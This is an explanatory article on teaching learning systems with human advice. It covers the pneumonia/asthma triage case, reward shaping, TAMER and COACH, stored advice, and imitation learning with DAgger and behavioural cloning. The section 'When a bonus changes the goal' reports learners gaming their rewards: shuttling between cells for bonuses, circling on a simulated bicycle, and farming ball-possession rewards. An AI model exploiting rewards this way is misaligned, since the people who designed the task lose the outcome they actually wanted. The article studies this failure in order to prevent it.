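# Teaching models with human advice: how knowledge passes from people to learning systems, and how advice is weighed against learned patterns

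## Who is the teacher, who is the learner, and what passes between them?

Machine-learning models learn most of their behaviour from data, such as past records, large bodies of text or the results of their own trial and error. People can also teach them directly, by performing a task for the model to copy, stating a rule, marking its attempts or explaining what went wrong. Research on learning from human advice covers how these signals change a model and what the model should do when a signal contradicts its data. The *teacher* is the source of the signal, usually a person, though many experiments use a program or a second model instead. The *learner* is the model whose behaviour the signal is meant to change.

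### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's systems, which produced readable rules, learned an odd one. It said that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general. The records contained this pattern because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher.

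Suppose a doctor tells the model that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the model keeps following its data, it will recommend sending asthmatics home, and some of them will die, so here it should presumably defer to the doctor. But always deferring is a poor general rule, as a small example from the same work shows. Medical experts had carefully divided age and other measurements into clinically sensible ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on those ranges instead of the raw numbers, it was slightly less accurate.

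More data of the same kind would not settle the matter either. The dataset held 14,199 patients, and ten times as many from the same hospitals would only have strengthened the asthma pattern. The doctor's claim is about asthmatics who go home, and the records presumably held very few of them. The right response also depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who can use a prediction of how patients fare under the care they actually get. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

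The project's researchers could have repaired their models by retraining without asthmatics, deleting the asthma feature, or altering the recorded outcomes. They still refused to use their neural networks, the most accurate models they had. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But nobody could read the networks to find which other patterns needed the same repair. Pregnancy, for instance, might have lowered the predicted risk for the same reason. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature, so a person could change the asthma weight by hand.

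### Policy, reward and action value

The triage example also introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives scores and adjusts its behaviour. The terms below follow *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (2021), a survey of the field. The numbers are invented.

A *policy* gives a probability for each action in each situation. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, it might put 0.8 on "send home" and 0.2 on "admit". A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome. In this example, recovery scores 100, death scores 0, and a hospital stay subtracts 5. An *action value* is the learner's estimate of the total reward from taking an action now and following its policy afterwards. If the learner estimates that 95% of such patients recover at home and 99% in hospital, sending the patient home is worth 95 and admission is worth 99 − 5 = 94, so sending the patient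 home is slightly better. If the doctor is right and only 80% would recover at home, sending the patient home is worth 80 and admission is much better. When one decision leads to another, a discount factor reduces later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 one step later adds 90 to the value of the current action.

A reinforcement learner corrects these values by experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, it moves the stored value part of the way towards the result it has just observed. With a step size of 0.1, a single death at home lowers the value of "send home" from 95 to 95 + 0.1 × (0 − 95) = 85.5. The learner could discover its mistake about asthma without a teacher by sending asthmatics home and recording who dies, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care to get cleaner data. Advice is most attractive in cases like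 this one, where a person already has information that the learner could get by trial and error only by causing serious harm.

Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). The reward is often a single number given at the end of an answer hundreds of tokens long, so it is hard to tell which tokens contributed to it.

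### Distillation and better-informed teachers

*Distillation* gives the learner more information than the teacher's choice alone, because it trains the learner's policy to match the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose the teacher's policy puts 0.9 on "admit" and 0.1 on "send home", while the learner's puts 0.5 on each. Distillation moves the learner's probabilities toward 0.9 and 0.1, so the learner picks up how sure the teacher is as well as which option the teacher chose.

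Training needs a measure of the gap between the two policies, and the usual one is the *KL divergence*. For each action, take the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the learner's, then average the results using the teacher's probabilities as weights:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The result is zero when the policies agree. Training raises the learner's score for actions it gives less probability than the teacher does, and lowers the score for actions it gives more. In a language model this comparison happens at every token, so the learner gets hundreds of signals per answer instead of one.

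Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the answer, here to 0.51. Robert and Qader explain that the forward version, computed above, pushes the learner to cover every option that is plausible under the teacher's policy, while the reverse version pushes it to settle on one. If a teacher divides its probability between two good antibiotics, forward KL favours a learner that gives probability to both, but reverse KL may lead the learner to drop one.

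A teacher may be worth copying because it is more capable or because it has more information. *Privileged information* is information available to the teacher, or during training, that the learner will not have when it acts. The theory goes back to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) gives the example of Learning by Cheating, a driving system in which a teacher with access to the true state of the scene trains a student that sees only camera images. In the pneumonia project, the treatment each patient later received would be privileged information, because a teacher can look it up in old files but the triage model has to decide before treatment.

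Teacher and learner can be the same model. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes *self-distillation* methods, in which both roles share one set of parameters and only the teacher role receives the extra information. A teacher that has read the patient's death certificate can be certain about a case even when the symptoms at admission were uninformative. The risk is that the learner copies this certainty but cannot reproduce it on new patients. Robert and Qader describe the result as memorised shortcuts that are unavailable once training ends.

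### Six kinds of teaching signal

A doctor can change the triage model in many ways. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* mainly distinguishes *demonstration*, in which the teacher performs the task, from *advice*, which the teacher gives without performing it. Advice can be general, so that it makes sense before training starts, or it can depend on the situation. Situational advice comes either before an action, as guidance, or after it, as feedback.

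| Teaching signal | What the doctor does | What the learner finds out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Triages fifty patients while the system records each decision | What a competent person does in those fifty cases | The reasons, and what to do with unfamiliar patients |
| General advice | States a rule beforehand: admit pneumonia patients who have asthma | The right action for a whole class of patients | Exceptions to the rule |
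| Suggested action | Looks at the next patient and recommends admission before the model decides | The right action for this patient | Which feature of the patient mattered |
| Evaluative feedback | Marks a decision to send someone home as wrong, or scores it −1 | That one action was bad | What would have been better, if there are more than two options |
| Correction | Replaces "send home" with "admit to intensive care" afterwards | A better action for that patient | Whether a still better one exists |
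| Explanation | Points out that the asthmatics in the records survived because of intensive care | Why the pattern holds, and so where it will fail | How far to change the prediction |

The last row applies more widely than the others. A doctor who says only that the model is wrong about asthma corrects one feature. If the doctor also explains that aggressive treatment hid the danger, people have reason to doubt any feature that prompts aggressive treatment. When Caruana and colleagues inspected their newer model, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause and wanted to investigate further before editing either feature.

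Corrections also give the learner less information than the word suggests. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a correction changes imperfect behaviour into something the person prefers to the original. The corrected behaviour may still not be the best, which is what a demonstration is generally assumed to show.

The literature uses all of these names inconsistently. Some authors count demonstrations as advice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, uses "feedback" for the whole range, including demonstrations. It also criticizes the training of language models for relying mostly on a single narrow signal, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. In triage, that would mean showing the doctor two ways of handling a patient and asking for a preference. The 2021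 survey counts such comparisons as evaluative feedback, which seems right, since they rank behaviour without showing how to improve it.

### From the Advice Taker to five steps

The hope of improving a program by talking to it is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker. He wanted people to be able to improve its behaviour merely by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside (McCarthy, 1960, *Programs with Common Sense*). He argued that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". McCarthy and Minsky, who planned the system together, described it in an MIT progress report as a way to instruct computers with declarative sentences as well as commands.

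McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program holds facts in logical notation: I am at my desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. It also has rules about where one can walk and drive, and a statement that I want to be at the airport. From these it deduces that I should walk to the car and then drive. McCarthy preferred facts to commands because the program can combine a fact with what it already has, and the person who supplies the fact needs to know less about the program's current state. Repairing the asthma weight was the older kind of instruction, since somebody had to open the model and change a number.

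One of McCarthy's premises was that "at" is transitive, so if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. In the discussion after the talk, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means something like "close to", a chain of such steps makes everything close to everything else. The Advice Taker was designed to deduce consequences from its premises, and the design included no step for checking whether they were true.

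Such a step appeared around 1980. *Knowledge Acquisition, Knowledge Programming, and Knowledge Refinement* (Hayes-Roth, 1980) reported on a two-year RAND Corporation project on transferring expertise from people to machines. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* credits Hayes-Roth and coworkers with a general framework for learning from advice and the first working advice-taking system, a card-playing program. Later authors summarised the framework in five steps, which the doctor's remark about asthma can illustrate.

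The learner first receives the advice or asks for it. Second, it represents the advice in some internal form, say as a link between asthma and the risk of death. A model that adds up weights cannot act on that link, so the learner's third step is to turn it into something usable, such as a requirement that the asthma weight be positive. Fourth, the learner integrates the result with what it already has. *Automated Advice Taking*, a set of lecture notes on the method, warns of redundancy and contradiction at this step. The new asthma weight contradicts the learned one, and it may overlap with the weight for wheezing, which the pneumonia records list as a separate feature. Finally, the learner judges the value of the advice.

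That fifth step is the weighing problem, and it is hard even when the advice is as sensible as the doctor's. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 people with severe sepsis in intensive care. Within 28 days, 34.4% of those without asthma had died, against 21.6% of those with stable asthma. Every patient was already in intensive care, so the explanation from the pneumonia records does not directly apply, although doctors may have admitted asthmatics at an earlier stage of illness. Sepsis is also a different condition, and the figures don't cover patients who go home. Still, they cast some doubt on a flat statement that asthma is dangerous, and a learner that gave that statement unlimited weight could overestimate the risk.

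According to the 2021 survey, the last three steps often merge into one operation in reinforcement learning. When they do, the designer has judged the advice's value in advance by fixing how strongly it will act, and the learner never revisits that judgement.

### How advice enters, and how much it counts

The logistic regression model shows why where advice enters a model and how much it changes the model are separate questions. The doctor's advice entered through the asthma weight, and Caruana and colleagues mention both setting that weight to zero and making it positive. At zero, asthma has no effect on the prediction. A positive weight requires a size, which the doctor never gave. Weights of 0.1 and 1 both agree with what the doctor said, but for a patient whose risk of death is otherwise 10%, the first raises the prediction to about 11% and the second to about 23%.

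Advice can enter a reinforcement learner at four points: the reward, the action values, the policy, or the choice of a single action. Even when advice enters at the same point, its weight can change the learner's decision. In the earlier example, the values were 95 for "send home" and 94 for "admit". Suppose the doctor's feedback is a bonus of 10 for admission, which the designer multiplies by a weight before adding it. With a weight of 0.05, the value of admission rises to 94.5 and the learner still sends the patient home. With a weight of 0.5, it rises to 99 and the learner admits the patient.

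If the designer adds the bonus only when the learner chooses an action, the stored values stay at 95 and 94, and the old behaviour returns as soon as the doctor stops advising. If the designer adds the same bonus to the stored values, the learner continues learning from the changed values. Some methods reduce the weight given to advice over time, and others use Bayes' rule to calculate it from the adviser's reliability. A trial that changes both where the advice is added and how much weight it gets cannot show which change made the difference.

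## How does a reinforcement learner use a person's advice?

The four points at which advice can enter a reinforcement learner are easiest to compare on a task much smaller than triage. In this task, the learner steps left or right along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with an exit to the right of C. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fully trained learner values a step to the right at 10 in C, 9 in B and 8.1 in A.

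At the start every stored value is 0, so the learner wanders until it reaches the exit. Suppose a teacher sees it in B and tells it to go right. The designer gives that advice a strength of 1, and the step size is 0.5. The table shows how this advice works through each of the four routes that *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* distinguishes. In the policy row, a preference is a score that the policy converts into a probability.

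| Route | What the advice changes in B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The learner steps right and receives 0 from the corridor plus 1 from the teacher, so the value of "right" rises to 0.5 | The next step from A into B raises "right" in A by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23 |
| Action value | The designer raises the value of "right" from 0 to 1 before the learner moves | The step into C earns nothing, and the ordinary update lowers the value to 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5 |
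| Policy | The preference for "right" rises from 0 to 0.5, and its probability from 50% to 62% | The value estimates stay at 0 |
| Choice of action | The learner steps right, and the advice changes no stored number | If the teacher also guides it out of C, the exit raises "right" in C to 5, and "right" in B gains 2.25 on the next run |

With the last route, bad advice only wastes steps, because the learner still bases its estimates on what actually happened. But it learns nothing from good advice until a reward arrives. The reward route works faster, but it makes the learner seek the teacher's approval as well as its other rewards.

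### Rules compiled into a network

In the corridor, a designer can find the right number in a table and change it. Larger tasks have too many situations for a table, so a neural network estimates the action values, and no single number in it corresponds to a rule such as "if an enemy is close on the left, go right". Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, dealt with this by making the rule part of the network. An observer watches the learner and occasionally writes a suggestion in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. The system translates each suggestion into units and inserts them into the network.

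The translation uses an older method for building neural networks from rules. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a new unit has a threshold of 6 and a weight of 4 on each of two inputs, "enemy close" and "enemy on the left". Either condition alone supplies 4, which leaves the unit off, while both together supply 8 and switch it on. The unit's outgoing weight of 2 then adds 2 to the value of going right.

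From then on, Q-learning adjusts these weights along with all the others. If enemies on the left turn out to be harmless, the unit's outgoing weight shrinks. If the rule holds only near walls, the unit can gain a connection to the input for walls. The learner thus tests its advice as it continues to play, whereas McCarthy's Advice Taker had no step for checking a premise.

Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward, whenever in training the observer gave it. Later advice could bring further gains, and the method also outperformed a naive way of using the same advice. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) on an earlier version of the system list four named pieces of advice, including "ElimEnemies" and "Surrounded". This suggests that the researchers wrote the advice before the experiment. If so, the results are better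 evidence of how well the network uses advice than of what advice an onlooker would think to type.

Someone also has to choose the starting weight of 2. A soccer-playing learner from 2004, also described in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, kept such numbers outside the network in a separate unit. This unit added a constant to an action's value when a rule recommended the action and subtracted one when a rule advised against it. If a rule was wrong, the learner's own estimate had to shift far enough in the opposite direction to cancel the constant. Maclin, Shavlik and others worked on the same difficulty in 2005. They first expressed advice as a minimum value, for instance that an action is worth at least 1 in certain situations, and then replaced this with preferences such as "prefer passing to shooting", presumably because people can rank two actions much more easily than they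 can assign a value to one.

### Predicting the teacher's approval

Most people won't write rules in a programming language, but they can say "good" and "bad". TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns from that kind of feedback. The learner uses the teacher's reactions to fit a model that predicts how much the teacher would approve of each action in each situation. It then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. A person's reaction comes a moment late, so TAMER spreads each signal over the actions taken in a fixed period before it.

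In its original form, TAMER ignores the environment's reward and looks only one step ahead. A learner in B compares the predicted approval for "right" with the predicted approval for "left", rather than adding up all the approval it might receive on the way to the exit. This assumes that a person's approval of an action already takes its consequences into account. Knox and Stone later tested this assumption by varying the discount factor applied to predicted approval, and a factor of zero worked best.

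Knox and Stone also tried eight ways of combining the approval model with an ordinary reward, including reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping adds the predicted approval to the reward, multiplied by a weight that shrinks over time. Action biasing adds the same weighted prediction to the action values when the learner chooses an action, without changing the stored values. Control sharing uses the approval model alone to choose the action some of the time. Action biasing did best in the first comparison, for which they had trained the approval model on people's feedback beforehand. In a later comparison, where the learner fitted the approval model while also learning from rewards, action biasing and control sharing did best.

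The corridor example suggests why. Suppose a learner has finished learning, and in B "right" is worth 9 and "left" is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. A confused teacher disapproves of "right" (−1) and approves of "left" (+1). With a weight of 2, action biasing compares 9 − 2 = 7 with 7.29 + 2 = 9.29, so the learner wrongly chooses "left". Once the weight has fallen to 0.5, the comparison is 8.5 against 7.79, and the learner chooses "right" again. It has nothing to unlearn because its stored values are still 9 and 7.29. If the disapproval had entered the reward, those values would have changed too, and the learner would have needed new experience to correct them.

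TAMER assumes that approval for an action stays the same over time, but people may not teach that way. For example, parents cheer a child's first steps but eventually stop. If a teacher praises "right" five times and then says nothing for fifteen more correct steps, a model that records silence as zero will lower its estimate of approval from 1 to 0.25, even though "right" is still just as good an action.

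COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, is based on the premise that people judge an action against the learner's current behavior. Praise then means that an action was better than usual, and it should fade as the learner improves. COACH therefore keeps no model of approval and applies each signal directly to the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, the update multiplies the feedback by the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, which is large for actions the learner rarely takes and small for actions it often takes. With the corridor's step size, praise for "right" raises its probability from 50% to 62%, but from 90% only to about 91%. If the learner at 90% takes a rare step to the left and is blamed for it, the probability of "right" rises to about 96%. When the teacher gives no feedback, the policy does not change.

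Experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal give another reason not to treat human feedback as a plain score. When people could only reward or punish a learner, they also used rewards to show it what to do next. A learner that treated these rewards as feedback on its last action learned the wrong thing. Learners performed significantly better once teachers had a separate way to give guidance.

### When a bonus changes the goal

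Adding approval to the reward can slow learning, but it can also do worse damage by changing which policy is best. Suppose the teacher in the corridor awards a bonus of 3 for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. From C, leaving earns 10 + 3 = 13. The learner can also step back to B, return to C for a bonus, and repeat this forever. Each round trip adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.81, so the total is 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.2. The best policy is now to move back and forth between B and C and never leave, even though every piece of advice was correct.

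A bonus of 1 would have been safe, since leaving would earn 11 and shuttling only 4.7. But the safe size depends on how heavily the learner discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same bonus makes shuttling worth almost 50.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from the 1990s in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same failure in robot soccer, where repeated bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

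Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. The bonus for a move is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where Φ is the potential and γ the discount factor. Let the potentials be 1 in A, 2 in B, 3 in C and 0 at the exit. Without discounting, the step from C back to B costs 2 − 3 = −1 and the return pays 3 − 2 = +1, so a round trip earns exactly nothing.

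With the discount factor of 0.9, the step back gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 and the return gives 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The return comes one step later, so the round trip is worth −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.57. Repeated forever, it adds up to −0.57 / (1 − 0.81) = −3. Leaving at once also gives 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. Whatever the learner does from C, its discounted bonuses add up to minus the potential of C, because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. Leaving is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 and shuttling 0 − 3 = −3, so the gap between them is 10, as it was without the bonuses.

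A bonus of this kind lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cannot change how the actions rank. The potential of the exit has to be zero, or the last step would leave an extra amount in the total. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of bonus may change the best policy in some task, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

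If the best policy stays the same, the bonus can help only by letting the learner find it sooner. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts its action values at the potentials. In B, a learner that starts from 0 and receives bonuses raises its value for "right" by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A learner that starts from 2 and receives no bonus raises it by the same amount, to 2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 2) = 2.35. In this case, giving advice through rewards is equivalent to giving it through initial values. The advice serves as a first guess about the values, which experience gradually overwrites.

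*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has nonetheless used simpler direct bonuses with no such guarantee. An engineer can manage without the theorem by watching the robot and adjusting the bonus if it goes in circles. That is harder when the bonuses come from spoken praise by a member of the public.

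### Advice that is not a potential

Teachers mostly comment on actions, but a potential scores situations, so their advice has to be converted. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to have the learner do this. The teacher supplies any signal, such as +1 for each approved action. The learner treats the negative of that signal as a second reward, estimates its long-run total for every action, and uses this changing estimate as the potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that no advice would change the best policy, as long as the potential started at zero.

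Behboudian, Harutyunyan and three colleagues later showed that this conclusion was wrong. When a potential depends on the action as well as the state, it shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, so the learner must add the potential back before comparing actions. The original proof used the potential's initial value, which was zero, so no correction seemed necessary. But the shift at any moment equals the current potential, which is no longer zero once the learner has received some advice.

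Once the potential has settled, it equals, by construction, γ times the next potential minus the advice. The bonus is γ times the next potential minus the present one, so it equals the advice. The learner therefore receives the teacher's raw signal as extra reward, which is the arrangement that led the cyclist to ride in circles.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four cells, where the teacher was a fixed function that gave +1 for moves away from the goal. The learner using the original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back fixed this. But when the teacher rewarded moves towards the goal instead, the corrected learner did worse than one with no advice. The potential was still growing more negative during the first fifty or so episodes, so the amount the learner added back was more negative than the amount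 behind its earlier bonuses. The difference penalized the moves the teacher had recommended.

Policy invariant explicit shaping keeps the advice out of the reward. The learner keeps one set of values for the real reward and another for the advice. When it chooses an action, it adds the two, with a weight on the advice that starts at 1 and drops by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. If the drop is spread over 50 episodes, the advice counts half as much in episode 26 as in the first. The method is similar to Knox and Stone's action biasing, except that the second set of values accounts for future advice and the learner needs no feedback collected in advance.

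With the misleading teacher, the learner found the best policy soon after the weight on the advice reached zero, even when that took 50 episodes. With helpful advice, it learned faster than an unadvised learner on a 20-by-20 grid, in balancing a pole on a cart, and in driving an underpowered car up a hill. All of these teachers were formulas, so their advice didn't reflect the lapses of attention or changes of mind that a person might have.

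The guarantee covers only the learner's final behavior. While the weight on the advice is high, bad advice still determines the learner's actions, so patients triaged in the early episodes could be harmed. Behboudian and colleagues also recommend fading bad advice quickly and good advice slowly, which requires the designer to judge the advice beforehand.

### Remembering advice

If advice affects only the learner's choice of action, the teacher has to repeat it each time the learner returns to the same state, unless the learner stores it. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) treat storage as a separate design decision. Whichever part of the learner the advice affects, the system can discard it after one use or keep it for later choices.

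Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, built a learner that retains spoken directions. When a person says "right", the learner moves right for a set number of steps and stores "right" for each new cell it passes through. On later visits it always follows the stored direction, until the person gives a new one. In the corridor, one "right" spoken in A would take the learner through B and C to the exit, on that run and every later one.

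In one simulation, a learner had to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. Given two directions, "down" and "right", it finished in 10 steps every time, for a reward of 102. Given four directions, it went around the radiation and finished in 12 steps, for a reward of 100. A method with an invariance guarantee would eventually have abandoned the longer route. Krening and Feigh wanted the learner to keep it, because a person who asks for the safer path should get it. Whether the learner should keep following advice that lowers its reward depends on whether the advice or the reward better reflects what the person wants, which can't be determined from a theorem about the reward.

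Storing advice also spread mistakes. In another simulation, a program gave advice on a random 20% of steps, and the learner carried each direction forward for five steps. It did better at first than a learner that applied each direction only once, but later it did worse. It had stored directions in cells where they led into a wall, and it kept walking into the wall until the program happened to give new advice there. Krening and Feigh point out that a human teacher would notice and say something.

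Twenty-four people then each trained the advice learner and a second learner, which used policy shaping to combine spoken praise and criticism with its own policy. The advice learner earned more reward after less training time, with about the same number of remarks, and people found it less frustrating and more intelligent. However, people gave directions such as "left" to the advice learner and judgments such as "bad" to the other, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of storing advice from the benefit of giving directions instead of judgments.

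A learner that stores advice by exact situation gets little use from it when situations never repeat exactly. Broad-persistent advising instead sorts situations into clusters and reuses advice from one situation throughout its cluster. These clusters can be very coarse. In an earlier experiment with a household robot, the standard procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave four for all the robot's camera images.

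In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the clusters with a measure of similarity. They first trained a network, the encoder, to predict a teacher's action from the last 16 situations. The learner stores each piece of advice under the encoder's internal summary of those situations. When no advice is available, it looks up the five most similar stored cases, provided they are similar enough, and takes a majority vote or an average of their actions. It reuses the result with a probability that starts at 80% and declines. The teachers were trained networks that advised on about half of all steps, and in the main experiments they were always accurate.

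Clustering and the encoders let the learner reuse advice far more often than exact matching did. In pole balancing, exact matching found a stored case 18 times on average, clustering about 6,000 times and the encoders about 28,000. On a simulated four-legged robot, exact matching never found one. There, clustering used only two clusters and reused advice more often than either encoder, but it improved more slowly early in training.

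The encoders' clearest benefit came early, and in one task, balancing a pole with pushes of varying strength, averaged advice eventually began to hurt the learner. On the four-legged robot, a looser standard of similarity gave a faster start but then kept the learner from settling at all. Liang and Cruz included a check that rejects stored actions that disagree too much, but it had no effect in the simpler pole task. The check required one action to have at least half the votes, which is always true when there are only two actions.

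The learner also did worse when the teacher was wrong 10% of the time, as did the other methods. The encoder measures whether two situations are alike, but nothing in the system measures whether the stored advice was good. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the early gain may come from the extra supervision the encoder received when it was trained on the teacher's actions, rather than from storing advice.

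A score can also be misleading while a learner is still receiving advice. They trained one of their teachers on a version of the four-legged robot with its velocity readings hidden, using help from another network that could see everything. The teacher averaged a reward of about 2,500 with that help, but only about 1,400 when it acted alone.

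## What does a learner gain by imitating a teacher, and what does it miss?

A reinforcement learner can check advice against its rewards. But in imitation learning, the learner copies a teacher's demonstrations, often without receiving any reward. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, treats the demonstrations as a list of examples, each pairing a situation with the action the teacher took. The learner adjusts its policy until it predicts those actions well.

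The main gain from imitation is that the learner doesn't have to find good behaviour by chance. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained learners to cross a grid with rivers of lava. After about a million steps, learners that had only a reward scored 0 out of 1, while learners that imitated a programmed expert scored 0.88. Imitation also saves people from having to write down a reward. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the example of robotic grasping, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to score.

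### How small errors compound

A cloned policy can go wrong because its own actions determine which situations come next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows this with a racing game on a track that floats in space. A person steered, and the learner used the screen image to imitate the steering. The learner's kart kept falling off the track, and more laps of demonstration did not help. The person's laps were all similar, so the learner got little information about how to recover from its own mistakes.

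The expected number of wrong steps has an upper limit. Suppose the task has T steps and the learner errs with average probability ε in the situations the teacher visits. Over a whole run, the chances of error add up to Tε. In the worst case, one error takes the learner somewhere the demonstrations never covered and every later step is wrong, so each error can result in up to T wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

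With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, a learner whose mistakes didn't affect later steps would make one mistake per run on average. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, one at every step, but the total gets that high only if all the errors behind the 1% rate fall on the first step. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step and never returns, it makes about 37 mistakes on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a formula for a learner that predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs, which gives about 29.

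The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.01%, a learner that never recovers makes about 0.5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 2 in a 200-step task.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher first performs the task, and the learner trains to copy its actions. Then the learner performs the task, and the teacher records what it would have done in every situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The kart's dataset then comes to include examples from the edge of the track.

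To see why this helps, imagine a run in which the learner takes the first few steps and the teacher finishes. Giving the learner one more step matters only if it disagrees with the teacher there, which happens with probability ε on average. A single mistake adds at most u to the task loss when the teacher takes over afterwards. Going from no learner steps to T therefore adds at most uTε to the expected loss.

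If the teacher needs three steps to recover from a mistake, the limit for the 100-step task is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3 wrong steps. If nobody can recover from a mistake, u is 100 and the limit is 100 again. The error rate now covers the situations the learner itself reaches. Getting it down to 1% may be harder, since the learner has to steer well at the edge of the track as well as in the middle.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples labelled by the person. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its actions. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a Mario trained only to copy it stayed stuck if it ended up pressed against one. DAgger's learner got into that position during training, received the right labels, and learned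 to get unstuck.

### When cloning is enough

The T² bound long served as an argument for asking the teacher. Foster and colleagues showed that it is too pessimistic about cloning as it is usually done. The old analysis counts wrong predictions, but most systems use the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the learner gave less probability to the teacher's action. The loss is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Summed over a demonstration, it measures how probable the whole run is under the learner's policy. Foster and colleagues used this to put an upper limit on the chance that the learner departs from the teacher at any point in a run. That limit is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and does not grow with the length of the task.

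Suppose the demonstrations bring that chance down to 1%. Then 99 runs in 100 match the teacher throughout, and the other loses at most 100 steps, so the expected loss is at most 1 step. The earlier figure of 37 steps was higher because it assumed an error rate of 1% per *step*, whereas a 1% chance per run is only about 0.01% per step. The new result is that the same demonstrations can bring the error rate down to this lower level.

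The result requires that the learner's model can represent the teacher's policy exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, and that the teacher always chooses the same action in the same situation. If the teacher's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. When all three conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of questioning the teacher beats cloning in general, although some can in particular cases. For example, if the teacher's way of beginning a task is hard to copy but a bad beginning is easy to correct, DAgger can learn just the correction instead.

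Their experiments used trained networks as teachers and gave each learner the same architecture as its teacher, so that it could represent the teacher's policy. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, imitation did not get worse as tasks got longer. It did get worse with length when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. The racing kart's learner probably could not represent its human teacher's policy, because it computed the steering as a weighted sum of pixel values.

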